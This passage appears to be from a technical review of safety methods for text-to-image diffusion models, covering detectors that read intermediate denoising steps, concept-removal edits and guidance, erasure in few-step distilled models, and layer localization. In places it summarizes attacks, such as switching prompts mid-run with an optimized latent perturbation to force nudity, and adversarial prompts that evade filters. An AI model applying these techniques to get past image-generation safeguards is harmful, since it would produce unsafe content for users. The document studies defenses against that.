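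The detector's results on different models and on adversarial prompts fit either explanation. Its average accuracy on plain prompts was 90.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 90.5% for 1.5 and 89.5% for 2.1. The detector did slightly better on adversarial prompts, which it had never trained on, with 93.8%, 93.8% and 91.3%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the predicted noise reflects what the model is about to draw, however the attacker disguises the text. In their two-dimensional plots of plain and adversarial sexual prompts, the two groups separated when plotted by the text encoder's output and overlapped when plotted by the predicted noise. The overlap is suggestive, but the plots contain no harmless prompts, so it may not be specific to unsafe content. A classifier that had only learned to flag whatever doesn't resemble a COCO caption would also catch adversarial prompts.

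### Many seeds under one prompt

In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) avoided the labelling problem. They wrote 7,640 prompts with the help of a language model, generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion XL, and had a vision-language model label every picture. They checked about a tenth of the labels by hand, mostly where two automatic labellers had disagreed.

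A prompt is a poor predictor of whether a single picture will be unsafe. In one test that ran I2P prompts with ten seeds each, 32% of the pictures were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. At most 27% of the prompts can have produced unsafe pictures all ten times, since a larger share would push the average above 32%. So at least 56% of the prompts produced both safe and unsafe pictures, and a text filter must misjudge some of these pictures because it gives the same verdict for every seed.

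Some of this variation is noise in the labels, though. To show how the seed matters, Liu and colleagues present two pictures generated from the same prompt about fingers on bare flesh. Both show hands, but the labeller called one harmless and the other sexual because the hands seemed intimate.

Wukong, their detector, lets the diffusion model run normally until step 10 and stops just before the last cross-attention layer in the U-Net's final up block. There it uses the layer's own weights the other way round. Instead of letting image positions query the prompt, it encodes seven words, one for each I2P category (with "illegal" for illegal activity and "wound" for self-harm), and lets the words query the image:

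$$F = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(EW_K)(hW_Q)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) hW_V'$$

Here $E$ contains the seven encoded words and $h$ contains the image features. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the frozen weights of the cross-attention layer, and only $W_V'$ is new. Each row of the softmax now sums to 1 over the image positions instead of over the prompt, so the row for "violence" gathers features from the positions with the highest attention scores for that word. A small trained network then converts each of the seven rows of $F$ into a probability.

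The detector's AUROC was 95.5% on Liu and colleagues' own test prompts, 87.7% on I2P and 93.6% on CoPro, another set of generated prompts. When they replaced the attention with a plain average over all positions, the AUROC on their own prompts fell to 86.5%. Giving some parts of the picture more weight therefore helps, which supports the view that the detector is using the picture's content.

The change in AUROC from step to step is better evidence. At step 1 the latent is pure noise, yet the AUROC already exceeded 70% on all three datasets. The prompt could explain this without any picture, because the features have already passed through nearly every cross-attention layer in the U-Net, and text filters scored between 66% and 78% on the team's own prompts. The AUROC then rose to a peak within the first ten steps. The encoded prompt is the same at every step, so the improvement must come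 from the latent. Either the latent increasingly reveals what this particular run will produce, or less noise makes the prompt's influence easier to detect.

Liu and colleagues have ten labelled pictures per prompt, so they could settle this by measuring how often Wukong scores an unsafe picture above a safe one from the same prompt. A detector that recognised only the prompt would score 50%. They report only pooled scores, from tests that also include harmless COCO captions. The seven filters they compare with Wukong read only text, but again, none was trained on Wukong's prompts and labels.

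### Changing the prompt partway through

Wukong grew out of a prompt-switching experiment by Liu and colleagues. They started Stable Diffusion on "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" and replaced the prompt with "A dog is on the grass" after one step. The final image still contained blood. They conclude that the first steps determine the image's basic structure, even though the latent still looks like white noise.

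This is one example, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs. It is shown next to a run that kept the original prompt throughout, but not one that used only the dog prompt from the same starting noise. Without that comparison, the reddish patches might have come from the noise itself. If the effect held generally, it would be strong evidence of early commitment, because the model ran without the unsafe prompt for 49 of the 50 steps.

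Han and Lee switched prompts in the opposite direction, starting each of 200 runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a harmless prompt and later substituting a matching prompt for nudity. When they switched at step 26, 72% of the pictures were unsafe. Switching at step 36 still produced 65%, compared with 44% with no attack. (For a switch at step 16, they report 60% in one table and 68% in another.) So nudity can enter a picture that has been developing harmlessly for 35 steps.

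This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of switching prompts. At the moment of the switch, Han and Lee also added a small disturbance to the latent, optimised to make the final picture as unsafe as possible. They limited the disturbance's length to 0.1, less than a thousandth of the latent's length, which is about 128 for 16,384 numbers with a variance of about 1. The new prompt probably caused most of the effect, but optimised disturbances can have effects out of proportion to their size, and Han and Lee don't report results for the switch alone.

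The two results are compatible because content that the model starts early may survive a change of prompt, and a late prompt may still add new content. The second possibility matters more for a detector, because a safe reading at step 5 holds only if nobody tampers with the run afterward. A concept's causal period, which is how long an intervention must act to remove it, is a separate measurement.

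### Decoding the half-finished picture

A detector can also decode the intermediate latent into pixels and look for unsafe content there. Its classifier never receives the encoded prompt or any U-Net features, so the prompt can affect the verdict only through the latent. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *FLOWGUARD* because they wanted one detector for many models. Wukong depends on the weights of a particular U-Net, whereas pictures look much the same whichever model made them.

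FlowGuard first needs a cheap decoder, since running the normal one at several steps is slow. For each model it fits a linear map from the latent $z_t$ to a small picture:

$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b$$

Fitting these decoders minimises the squared difference between their output and the normal decoder's, and needs no safety labels. About 100 latent–image pairs were enough to produce recognisable 128 × 128 pixel images, though with blurred detail and slightly wrong colours. The smallest decoder has 12 parameters, about the number needed to mix four latent channels into three colours.

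FlowGuard applies the map to the noisy latent, not the predicted clean latent, so the small picture is full of noise. To reduce this noise, it uses a low-pass filter, which converts the picture into spatial frequencies, deletes those beyond a fixed radius, and converts back. The filter removes more noise than content because noise is spread over all frequencies, while the broad shapes of a picture lie mostly in the low ones.

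An image classifier then labels the filtered picture. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained it with a curriculum, starting with easy examples. The first of four stages used pictures from steps 30 to 49, when little noise remains, and the last used steps 20 to 30. Without the curriculum, the classifier's F1 score peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the detector flags.) Evidently, a classifier that has learned to classify pictures at one noise level can do worse at another, even when the picture is clearer. Steering directions reused across steps may have a similar problem.

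The classifier trained on pictures from FLUX.1, FLUX.2, PixArt, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3. At step 20 of 50, its F1 on these models was between 0.86 and 0.90. Four other models were new to it, apart from their linear decoders:

| Model not used in training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 83% | 66% | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 80% | 85% | 65% | 0.74 |
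| Z-Image | 89% | 90% | 85% | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image | 83% | 89% | 87% | 0.88 |

FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, although its training included models closely related to both. Its score on Qwen-Image overstates how well it works, because 496 of the 696 test pictures were unsafe and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.83. Its large lead over existing detectors is also less impressive than it sounds, because those detectors were built for finished pictures, and one of them flagged every picture at step 20.

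The test set's labels are good because people judged the finished pictures, so a high score means that FlowGuard predicted how the picture would turn out. F1 rose steadily from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end, without the mid-run dip seen in In-Generation Detection. Yang, Pan and colleagues include no prompt-only baseline and store only one run per prompt for each model, so some of the early score could come from colours and compositions that unsafe prompts tend to produce whether or not the result is unsafe. They also leave Wukong and In-Generation Detection out of their comparison, so the three detectors can't be ranked by their published scores, which come from different tests.

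Han and Lee instead use the predicted clean latent, which is blurry early on but not covered in noise. They decode it with the normal decoder and combine scores from NudeNet (weight 0.4) and OpenAI's moderation tool (weight 0.6). Because this is slow, they trained a probe on 5,000 unmodified runs to predict the combined score directly from the latent and the step number. The probe is a convolutional network with about 0.4 million parameters. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the probe's output to decide every few steps how strongly to push the run away from unsafe content.

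The probe's AUROC of 96% measures how well it predicts the checkers' labels for the provisional picture at the same step. If nudity is still an unrecognisable blur at step 5 and the checkers label the picture safe, the probe is scored as correct for labelling it safe too. The 96% therefore doesn't show how early the probe or the checkers can predict whether the finished picture will be unsafe.

To find out when the signal appears, Han and Lee compared each provisional picture with the final one using CLIP, a model that represents a picture's content as a vector. The similarity rose throughout the run but passed 0.90 only by step 36 and 0.95 by step 41, much later than when the other detectors already do well. These results are compatible because CLIP similarity covers everything in the picture, and a nude body may be clear long before the rest is. For the same reason, the test can't show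 when unsafe content in particular appears. That would require comparing the probe's reading at each step with the checkers' result for the finished picture. Han and Lee do treat early readings with caution. In the reward for the second network, a change in the probe's score counts up to ten times as much late in the run as at the start.

### Mapping where nudity is forming

The prompt rarely determines where in the frame a body will appear. The starting noise strongly influences the position, so a detector that marks the right place early must be using the partly formed image. Li and colleagues built such a detector for Detect-and-Guide. The ordinary attention map for "nude person" also highlights the background and animals, so they kept the diffusion model frozen and trained the token's embedding, the vector that represents the words.

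They needed only eight generated pictures, five with nudity and three without, in various styles and with some cats and dogs among them. For the five, a segmentation tool outlined the body and left out hair and faces. For the other three, the target was an empty mask. Li and colleagues saved the image features that entered the cross-attention layers at all 50 steps, computed the map that the trained embedding $c$ would produce from them, and adjusted $c$ to minimise

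$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\sum_{i} y_i \log \hat A_i(h_t^{\ell}, c)$$

where $y_i$ marks whether position $i$ lies inside the outline and $\hat A_i$ is the value of the map there, scaled to run from 0 to 1. (The full loss also treats positions outside the outline as a class of their own.) The outline comes from the finished picture but serves as the target at every step, so the embedding has to mark, from noisy features, where nudity is going to be. Li and colleagues used only the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 layers, because the 64 × 64 features were too noisy to help.

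During generation, the method computes this map alongside the normal attention, so it works even if the user's prompt never mentions nudity. A position counts as nude if its value is above 0.5, and a "nude wall" produces only a few such values. The map also controls the correction, which pushes the noise estimate away from sexual content only in the marked region. The correction's strength depends on the value at each position and on an area factor, which is five times the marked share of the picture. A body that fills a fifth of the frame therefore gets a factor of 1.

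The training loss averages over all steps, so a low loss doesn't show how early the outline becomes accurate. The outline could become accurate early, since Chen and colleagues' probes located ordinary objects within the first third of a run.

### Violence and weapons

In-Generation Detection is the only one of these detectors with a separate score for violence. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its accuracy was 89.0% for violence prompts and 89.5% for sexual ones, with prompts labelled according to their source. When Yang, Shi and colleagues used the classifier to predict the category at step 5, it correctly identified 94% of clean prompts but only 67% of prompts for shocking images, its best unsafe category. Distinguishing I2P prompts from COCO prompts was evidently much easier than distinguishing one kind of unsafe content from another.

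Wukong outputs a probability for violence, but Liu and colleagues report only scores pooled over the seven categories. FlowGuard's results also combine all kinds of unsafe images, and Li and colleagues trained their token only on nudity. There is even less evidence for weapons. Yang, Shi and colleagues plotted the predicted noise for 50 prompts about shootings, which formed a separate cluster from prompts about nudity or blood. Bicycles, boats and trains also formed separate clusters in the same kind of plot, so the predicted noise reflects the prompt's subject, whether or not it is dangerous.

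## Which denoising steps an intervention must cover

A service that detects nudity at step 5 can abandon the run. To deliver a harmless picture instead, it must choose which steps to intervene at. Intervening at every step takes time and may change parts of the picture that were fine, but intervening at only some steps may leave the unsafe content in place.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing*, searched for the necessary steps by experiment. They used Kosmos-G, in which a language model processes text and images together and passes the result to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users can supply a photograph and ask for its subject in a new scene, so a nude or violent photograph can introduce content absent from the text prompt. Their safeguard, Causal Representation Editing, changes the output of the U-Net's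 cross-attention layers only during the concept's causal period, the steps found necessary for that concept.

### Projecting a concept out of cross-attention

Each cross-attention layer runs twice with the same image queries. The first pass uses the user's prompt and gives the normal output $A$. The second uses an example of the unsafe concept and gives $\tilde A$. The edit then removes the part of $A$ that points along $\tilde A$:

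$$A' = A - \frac{A^\top \tilde A}{\lVert \tilde A\rVert^2}\,\tilde A$$

If $A = (3, 4)$ and $\tilde A = (2, 0)$, the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, the edit subtracts (3, 0), and (0, 4) remains. An $\tilde A$ ten times as long would give the same result, so the edit's strength doesn't need tuning. The queries come from the partly denoised image, so $\tilde A$ changes from step to step, and the method doesn't rely on one steering direction for the whole run.

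The projection removes everything that $A$ shares with the example, including safe content. If the example shows a nude person on a beach, the projection may also remove some of the beach. When there are several unsafe concepts, the method subtracts a projection for each, so it subtracts any overlap between them more than once.

To limit this damage, a classifier first checks the user's reference picture, and the edit runs only if the classifier finds an unsafe concept there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy.

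### Searching for the causal period

Let $f$ be a classifier's confidence that the concept appears in a picture, and $G_{[s,e]}$ a picture generated with the edit active from step $s$ to step $e$. Dong and colleagues call a window $[s^*, e^*]$ a causal period if every other window of the same length or shorter satisfies

$$f(G_{[s,e]}) \ge f(G_{[s^*,e^*]}) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. In other words, no other window that short removes the concept as well. The definition doesn't require the window to remove the concept completely, and it doesn't fix the length. With $\delta = 0$, the best single step qualifies, because its only rivals are other single steps. In practice, the search procedure determines the length.

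They call this procedure "assess-with-exclusion". It starts with the edit active at every step, then switches it off at step 1, at steps 1 and 2, and so on, until the classifier's confidence rises. It then works backwards from the last step in the same way. With invented scores, a ten-step run might go like this:

| Steps edited | Classifier's confidence (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.06 | Starting point |
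| 2–10 | 0.06 | Drop step 1 |
| 3–10 | 0.05 | Drop step 2 |
| 4–10 | 0.31 | Keep step 3 and go to the other end |
| 3–9 | 0.05 | Drop step 10 |
| 3–8 | 0.05 | Drop step 9 |
| 3–7 | 0.04 | Drop step 8 |
| 3–6 | 0.22 | Keep step 7 and stop |

The search returns steps 3 to 7 after trying eight of the 55 possible windows. For a 50-step run, it tries at most about 50 of the 1,275 windows.

The shortcut can stop the search too early. Dong and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0 for every concept, so any rise in confidence ends the search in that direction. If the window 3–9 had scored 0.06, the search would have returned steps 3 to 10, eight steps when five would be enough. A larger $\delta$ could keep such noise from ending the search, but the rule in their text differs from the one in their pseudocode. In the text, the search can continue after a rise smaller than $\delta$, while in the pseudocode it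 continues only if confidence falls by at least $\delta$.

The search also never returns to a step it has dropped. Suppose editing only steps 1–4 would have given a score of 0.03. This window is shorter than steps 3–7 and would remove the concept better, so 3–7 would not be a causal period by the paper's definition. The search would miss the shorter window because it drops step 1 at the start.

A causal period also depends on the edit, since a stronger edit, or one at other layers, might need fewer steps. The period shows when removal works, which may be well after the concept starts to form. If an object starts to form at step 1 but edits from step 3 onward can still remove it, the search drops step 1.

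### The periods found, and what the results cover

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues give two periods for objects, labelled [1, 22] and [3, 19], and two for art styles, labelled [1, 21] and [4, 28]. The labels seem to count up from 0 at the noisiest step, as the paper's attention maps do. If so, the objects' periods are steps 2–22 and 4–19 of 50, and the styles' are steps 2–21 and 5–28, all give or take a step.

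All four periods lie mostly in the first half of the run. Dong and colleagues expected layout and outlines to form before colour and texture, which would give styles later periods than objects. One style fits this, but the other has almost the same period as the first object. The paper gives no period for nudity, violence or weapons, so it doesn't show which steps an edit must cover to remove them.

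The appendix also shows images from one prompt with a 17-step editing window placed at six different points in the run. This kind of test can show whether early edits matter more than late ones, but the appendix gives no scores for it. Repeating it on a few hundred nudity prompts and scoring the final images with NudeNet would answer the question much more directly than the search does.

In the main test, Kosmos-G had to combine a portrait with one of ten ImageNet objects, such as a church or a chain saw. An image classifier ranked the object first in 36.26% of the unmodified pictures and in none of the edited ones. The figure was 22.48% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.66% with ProtoRe, an earlier method from the same group. The church result is the most impressive, falling from 96.6% to 0, compared with 15.6% under ProtoRe. The cassette player result is the least impressive, because the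 classifier had found the object in only 5.2% of the unmodified pictures. Ruined pictures would also score zero, and Dong and colleagues give only example pictures as evidence of image quality, with no FID or CLIP score.

On four art styles, the average fell from 32.6% to 2.1%. Here the same two classifiers were trained to recognise unsafe reference pictures and to score the results. One still detected the Disney style in 11.4% of the edited pictures, while the other detected it in 1.3%.

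The I2P results are the only ones for sexual and violent content:

| Reported I2P score | Safe Latent Diffusion | ProtoRe | Causal Representation Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Violence | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Average of seven categories | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

These numbers are hard to use because Dong and colleagues don't name the detector or give a score for the unmodified model. I2P contains only text, so the classifier has no reference picture to judge, and they don't explain what triggered the edit or which steps it covered.

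Restricting the edit to the causal period saves little time. Generating 100 images took 226 seconds without the edit and 246 seconds with the restricted edit. Dong and colleagues say the restriction nearly halves the overhead, so editing every step would presumably add about 40 seconds instead of 20, a difference of 0.2 seconds per image. Doing less damage to harmless content would be a better reason to restrict the edit, but they don't compare image quality with and without the restriction.

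Intervening only within a window of steps also leaves the other steps unprotected. Han and Lee made a harmless run produce nudity by changing the prompt at step 36 and slightly disturbing the latent, long after an edit covering steps 2 to 22 would have ended. This is less of a worry for a service that controls the sampler, the setting Dong and colleagues assume.

### Guidance with a warm-up, and guidance that follows the evidence

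An older way to choose the steps is to fix them in advance. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with I2P, adds a safety term to classifier-free guidance. Leaving out some refinements, it is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\Big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \mu\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)\Big)$$

where $u$ is a text describing unsafe content and $\mu$ sets the strength. During a warm-up at the start of the run, the safety term is off, so the user's prompt can settle the composition first. A longer warm-up keeps the picture closer to the one the user would have got, but it gives unsafe content more time to become established.

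*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested three presets of Safe Latent Diffusion on P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 85% of the prompts. The rate was 91% with both the medium and strong presets, and 79% with the maximum preset. The presets change both the warm-up and the guidance strength, so we can't tell from these results how much the warm-up matters.

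Their own method replaces the schedule with a test at every step. The network makes three noise estimates, with the user's prompt $c$, with the unsafe text $u$ and with no prompt. The evidence for the unsafe concept at that step is

$$p_t = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,u)\rVert^2$$

This is large when the user's prompt pulls the estimate far from the one without a prompt and close to the one for unsafe content. The method multiplies $p_t$ by $k/2$ and adds a weighted average of the evidence from earlier steps, which gives a score $S_t$. If $S_t$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the step proceeds normally. Otherwise the method corrects the estimate along $\Delta_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$:

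$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \lambda\,\frac{S_t-\tau}{k\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2}\,\Delta_t$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold. Choi and colleagues found that a larger correction worked better and used $\lambda = 1.8$ for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with $k = 16$ and $\tau = 30$. For example, a score of 46 exceeds the threshold by 16, so if $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$ is 4, the method subtracts 1.8 × 16/(16 × 4) = 0.45 times $\Delta_t$.

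On P4D, the new method reduced the rate of nudity from 85% to 2.6%, while negative guidance with a fixed weight reduced it to 34%. Fixed guidance also changed harmless pictures more, with an FID of 51.7 relative to the unmodified model's pictures, against 36.1 for the new method. For violence, the unsafe text was "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded". On one set of adversarial violence prompts, Q16 flagged 99% of the unmodified model's pictures, 76% with fixed guidance and 30% with the new method.

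The choice of words for $u$ may have helped a little, because Choi and colleagues chose the words for nudity by scoring candidates on pictures from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of their test sets. With eight words suggested by a language model instead, the rate of nudity on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16% to 27%. On P4D it was 5.3%, still far below the 33% for fixed guidance with the same words.

They also tested each version on the other kind of content. The nudity rate on P4D was 83% with the violence version, and the nudity version left the violence rate at 87% on the same set where the violence version brought it to 30%. If the guidance worked by degrading images in general, both rates should have been much lower.

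The threshold $\tau$ controls how readily the method intervenes. Lowering it from 45 to 0 reduced nudity on MMA-Diffusion from 21% to 8% but raised the FID on harmless captions from 31 to 52. Intervening more often therefore degrades harmless images, which supports choosing steps carefully. When Choi and colleagues lowered $k$, the weight on current evidence, from 16 to 2 and scaled $\tau$ to match, nudity on MMA-Diffusion rose from 16% to 39%. The image at the current step seems to be a better guide to when to intervene than earlier steps are.

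These results don't identify an early or late window, because they are totals over whole runs and don't show at which steps the score exceeded the threshold. The method also varies both the strength and the timing of the correction, so a useful comparison would apply the same total correction at fixed steps. Skipping the correction at some steps saves no time, because the method has to test every step first, and the extra noise estimate raises the time per picture from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds.

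### Models with only a few steps

Developers increasingly release models that finish in one to four steps. They usually make them by distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce in a few steps what its teacher does in dozens. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) compared two students with their teachers on 1,000 explicit prompts, using five pictures per prompt. A picture counted as unsafe only if NudeNet detected breasts, buttocks, genitals or an anus.

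Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 28 steps, produced nudity in 24% of its pictures, and its four-step student, Turbo, did so in 32%. Ziv and Sharif trained a student of FLUX.1-dev themselves, using a method called SCFM, and left out training pictures that scored high for sexual content. The rate still rose from 26% for the teacher at 50 steps to 33% for the student at four. However, they ran the student at a guidance scale of 5 and the teacher at 3.5, so part of the increase may come from stronger guidance rather than fewer steps.

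Running one model with fewer steps is a cleaner test, and the effect is smaller:

| Unsafe pictures | Default steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (default 28) | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Nudity, FLUX.1-dev (default 50) | 25.6% | 28.1% |
| Violence, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (default 28) | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Violence, FLUX.1-dev (default 50) | 54.6% | 55.5% |

All four rates rise, but a difference of 0.6 points over 5,000 pictures could easily be due to chance. Ziv and Sharif also used one erotic prompt to generate 200 pictures at each of several step counts, always from the same starting noise. On FLUX.1-dev, the pictures' CLIP similarity to "nudity" rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight steps.

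For violence, the students don't consistently do worse than their teachers. Q16 flagged 60% of pictures from the FLUX student and 55% from its teacher, but 56% from Turbo and 62% from its teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Fewer steps probably make these models somewhat less safe, but the evidence is stronger for nudity than for violence, and the cause is unclear.

### Erasing concepts from few-step models

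Ziv and Sharif also applied erasure methods to teachers and students. They emphasise that more nudity remains in the students, but the students also started with more. Dividing the rate after erasure by the rate before gives a fairer comparison:

| Share of nudity remaining | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 34% | 47% | 22% | 26% |
| EraseAnything | 61% | 93% | 32% | 50% |
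| UCE | 76% | 70% | 82% | 85% |

EraseAnything is much less effective on the students and has almost no effect on Turbo. For ESD on FLUX, most of the gap disappears. UCE works slightly better on Turbo than on its teacher.

To explain the failures, Ziv and Sharif looked at how ESD works. It fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for "nudity" moves away from the concept, along the difference between the predictions with and without the word:

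$$d = v_\theta(z_t, c) - v_\theta(z_t)$$

The average cosine similarity between $d$ in the distilled model and the same difference in its teacher was 0.30 for Turbo and 0.64 for the FLUX student. Distillation builds guidance into Turbo's prediction with a prompt but never directly trains the prediction without one, so the difference between them may no longer isolate the concept. When Ziv and Sharif also added small random disturbances to the latents and the weights, Turbo's predictions changed about twice as much as its teacher's, while the FLUX student's changed about as much as its teacher's. In the heavily distilled models, $d$ was most inflated and the predictions were most sensitive at high noise levels, where much of a few-step run takes place.

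The proposed defence, DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), keeps ESD's loss but changes the latents used for training. ESD takes them from the model's own denoising run, so training on a four-step model covers only a few noise levels, most of them high. DICE generates a clean latent of the concept with the original student, then mixes in noise along rectified flow's straight path, at a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

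A second loss term reduces attention to the word "nude", and a third keeps the edited model's predictions close to the original student's. Training takes about five minutes on one H100 processor.

DICE reduced nudity from 32% to 3.2% on Turbo, from 33% to 5.3% on the FLUX student, and from 23% to 4.6% on FLUX.1-schnell. Violence fell less, from 56% to 22% on Turbo, from 60% to 38% on the FLUX student, and from 60% to 32% on FLUX.1-schnell. A second detector of sexual content still flagged 43% of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66%. An attack that optimises each prompt against the defended model still produced nudity for 45% of prompts on FLUX.1-schnell and 50% on the FLUX student.

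In one ablation, Ziv and Sharif switched back to using latents from the model's own run. On FLUX.1-schnell, nudity rose to 8.0% and picture quality fell. On Turbo, nudity fell slightly, to 2.7%, but quality dropped much more than under the full method. Training across all noise levels may therefore help even when the model uses only four of them. But the ablation changed both the noise levels and how the latents were made, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

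DICE changes the weights, so it acts at every step. Ziv and Sharif didn't test edits limited to some steps, but a window found on a 50-step model can't be reused by step number on a model with fewer steps. Steps 2 to 22 of 50 span roughly 2% to 44% of the run. In a four-step run, that range covers most of step 1 and most of step 2. Because an edit can't act on part of a step, it would have to cover the whole first half of the run or leave much of the window uncovered. A one-step model has no early or late window, so only the choice of layers remains.

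Noise level is a better unit than step number for transferring an intervention window from a teacher model to its student, but this assumes that both models form the concept at the same noise level. Researchers could check this with little compute by testing every possible window, since a four-step run has only ten.

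## Which U-Net layers and neurons carry unsafe concepts

Anyone who edits a U-Net has to choose where in the network and at which steps to act. Researchers have mapped these networks layer by layer, but only for concepts such as everyday objects, art styles and colours. For nudity, the evidence comes mostly from removal experiments, which delete or retrain some of the weights and measure how much nudity remains. These experiments suggest that nudity depends on less than a thousandth of the weights, which seems to conflict with the maps, where a concept appears to be spread over much of the U-Net.

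### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion in 2023. Each test compares three runs. In the clean run, the model generates an image from a caption such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh". In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one U-Net layer's activations with those from the clean run at every denoising step. If the style returns, they call the layer causal. They tested 70 layers this way, including cross-attention, self-attention and residual (convolutional) layers.

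They measured a layer's effect by how much restoring it changed the match between picture and caption:

$$\text{effect} = \left|\,\text{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so the researchers ranked layers by the first. To set a threshold for each attribute, they used ten prompts and asked people whether the restored pictures were faithful to the caption. The threshold was the lowest average score among the layers that passed.

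Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and their positions varied by attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colour or action. The cross-attention layer in the middle block was causal only for action.

This tests whether a layer is sufficient to restore the concept, but the test is easy to pass. The restored activations come from a run in which a Van Gogh house is already forming, so they can carry parts of that picture as well as anything the layer encodes about Van Gogh. When Basu and colleagues corrupted the entire text embedding instead of one phrase, restoring certain single layers still brought back something close to the original picture. The higher density in the up blocks may have a similar cause, because those layers are closest to the output.

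The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Of the self-attention and feed-forward layers in its 12 blocks, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, restored the picture for all four attributes. The order of computation may explain why. In CLIP's encoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A repair in the first layer gives later tokens a clean version to attend to in every block that follows, whereas a repair in a higher layer comes after the noise has already affected them.

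Basu and colleagues then edited that layer's output matrix $W$. They chose captions containing the unwanted concept and paired each with a replacement caption. With $k_i$ as the matrix's input for the unwanted caption and $v_i$ as its original output for the replacement, they minimised

$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

where $W'$ is the original matrix. The solution needs no training:

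$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with $W' = 3$, $k = 2$, $v = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the new weight would be (3 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 1. The layer's output for the unwanted caption would fall from 6 to 2, closer to the target of 1. A larger $\lambda$ would keep the weight closer to 3.

The edit takes under a second. It removed styles and objects when applied to the first self-attention layer but had almost no effect at the other 11. Causal tracing therefore predicted where an edit would work in this encoder, which it did not do in the language model that Hase and colleagues studied.

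None of this work tested unsafe content. The object captions include a knife, but only in everyday scenes such as a kitchen or a park. An edit tied to the token "nude" would probably also have little effect on I2P prompts, which rarely use the word.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Only some models have the single text-encoder site. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. They found the site again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, a U-Net model that reads prompts with T5. In the U-Net, causal layers were still common in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only about 5% of layers were causal in XL, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer.

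They therefore designed another test, LocoGen, which gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the others throughout generation. For example, two layers receive "a painting" while the others receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses the style, those two layers control it. The method tries every set of $m$ adjacent layers and averages the CLIP score for each over a set of prompts. A model with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M - m + 1$ such sets, so 16 layers with $m = 2$ give 15 candidates. LocoGen uses the smallest $m$ that changes the picture enough.

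The table gives the first layer of the best run for each model, and these runs are two to five layers long. "Facts" are things like who the US president is.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Objects | Styles | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | varies with prompt | varies with prompt | varies with prompt |

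In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the layers that control specific content are in or near the middle block. In DeepFloyd, their location varies even within one kind of content. Among artistic styles, layer 12 controls Van Gogh's and layer 16 controls Monet's. Among heads of state, the layers that control the US president start at layer 12, and those that control the British monarch start at layer 6.

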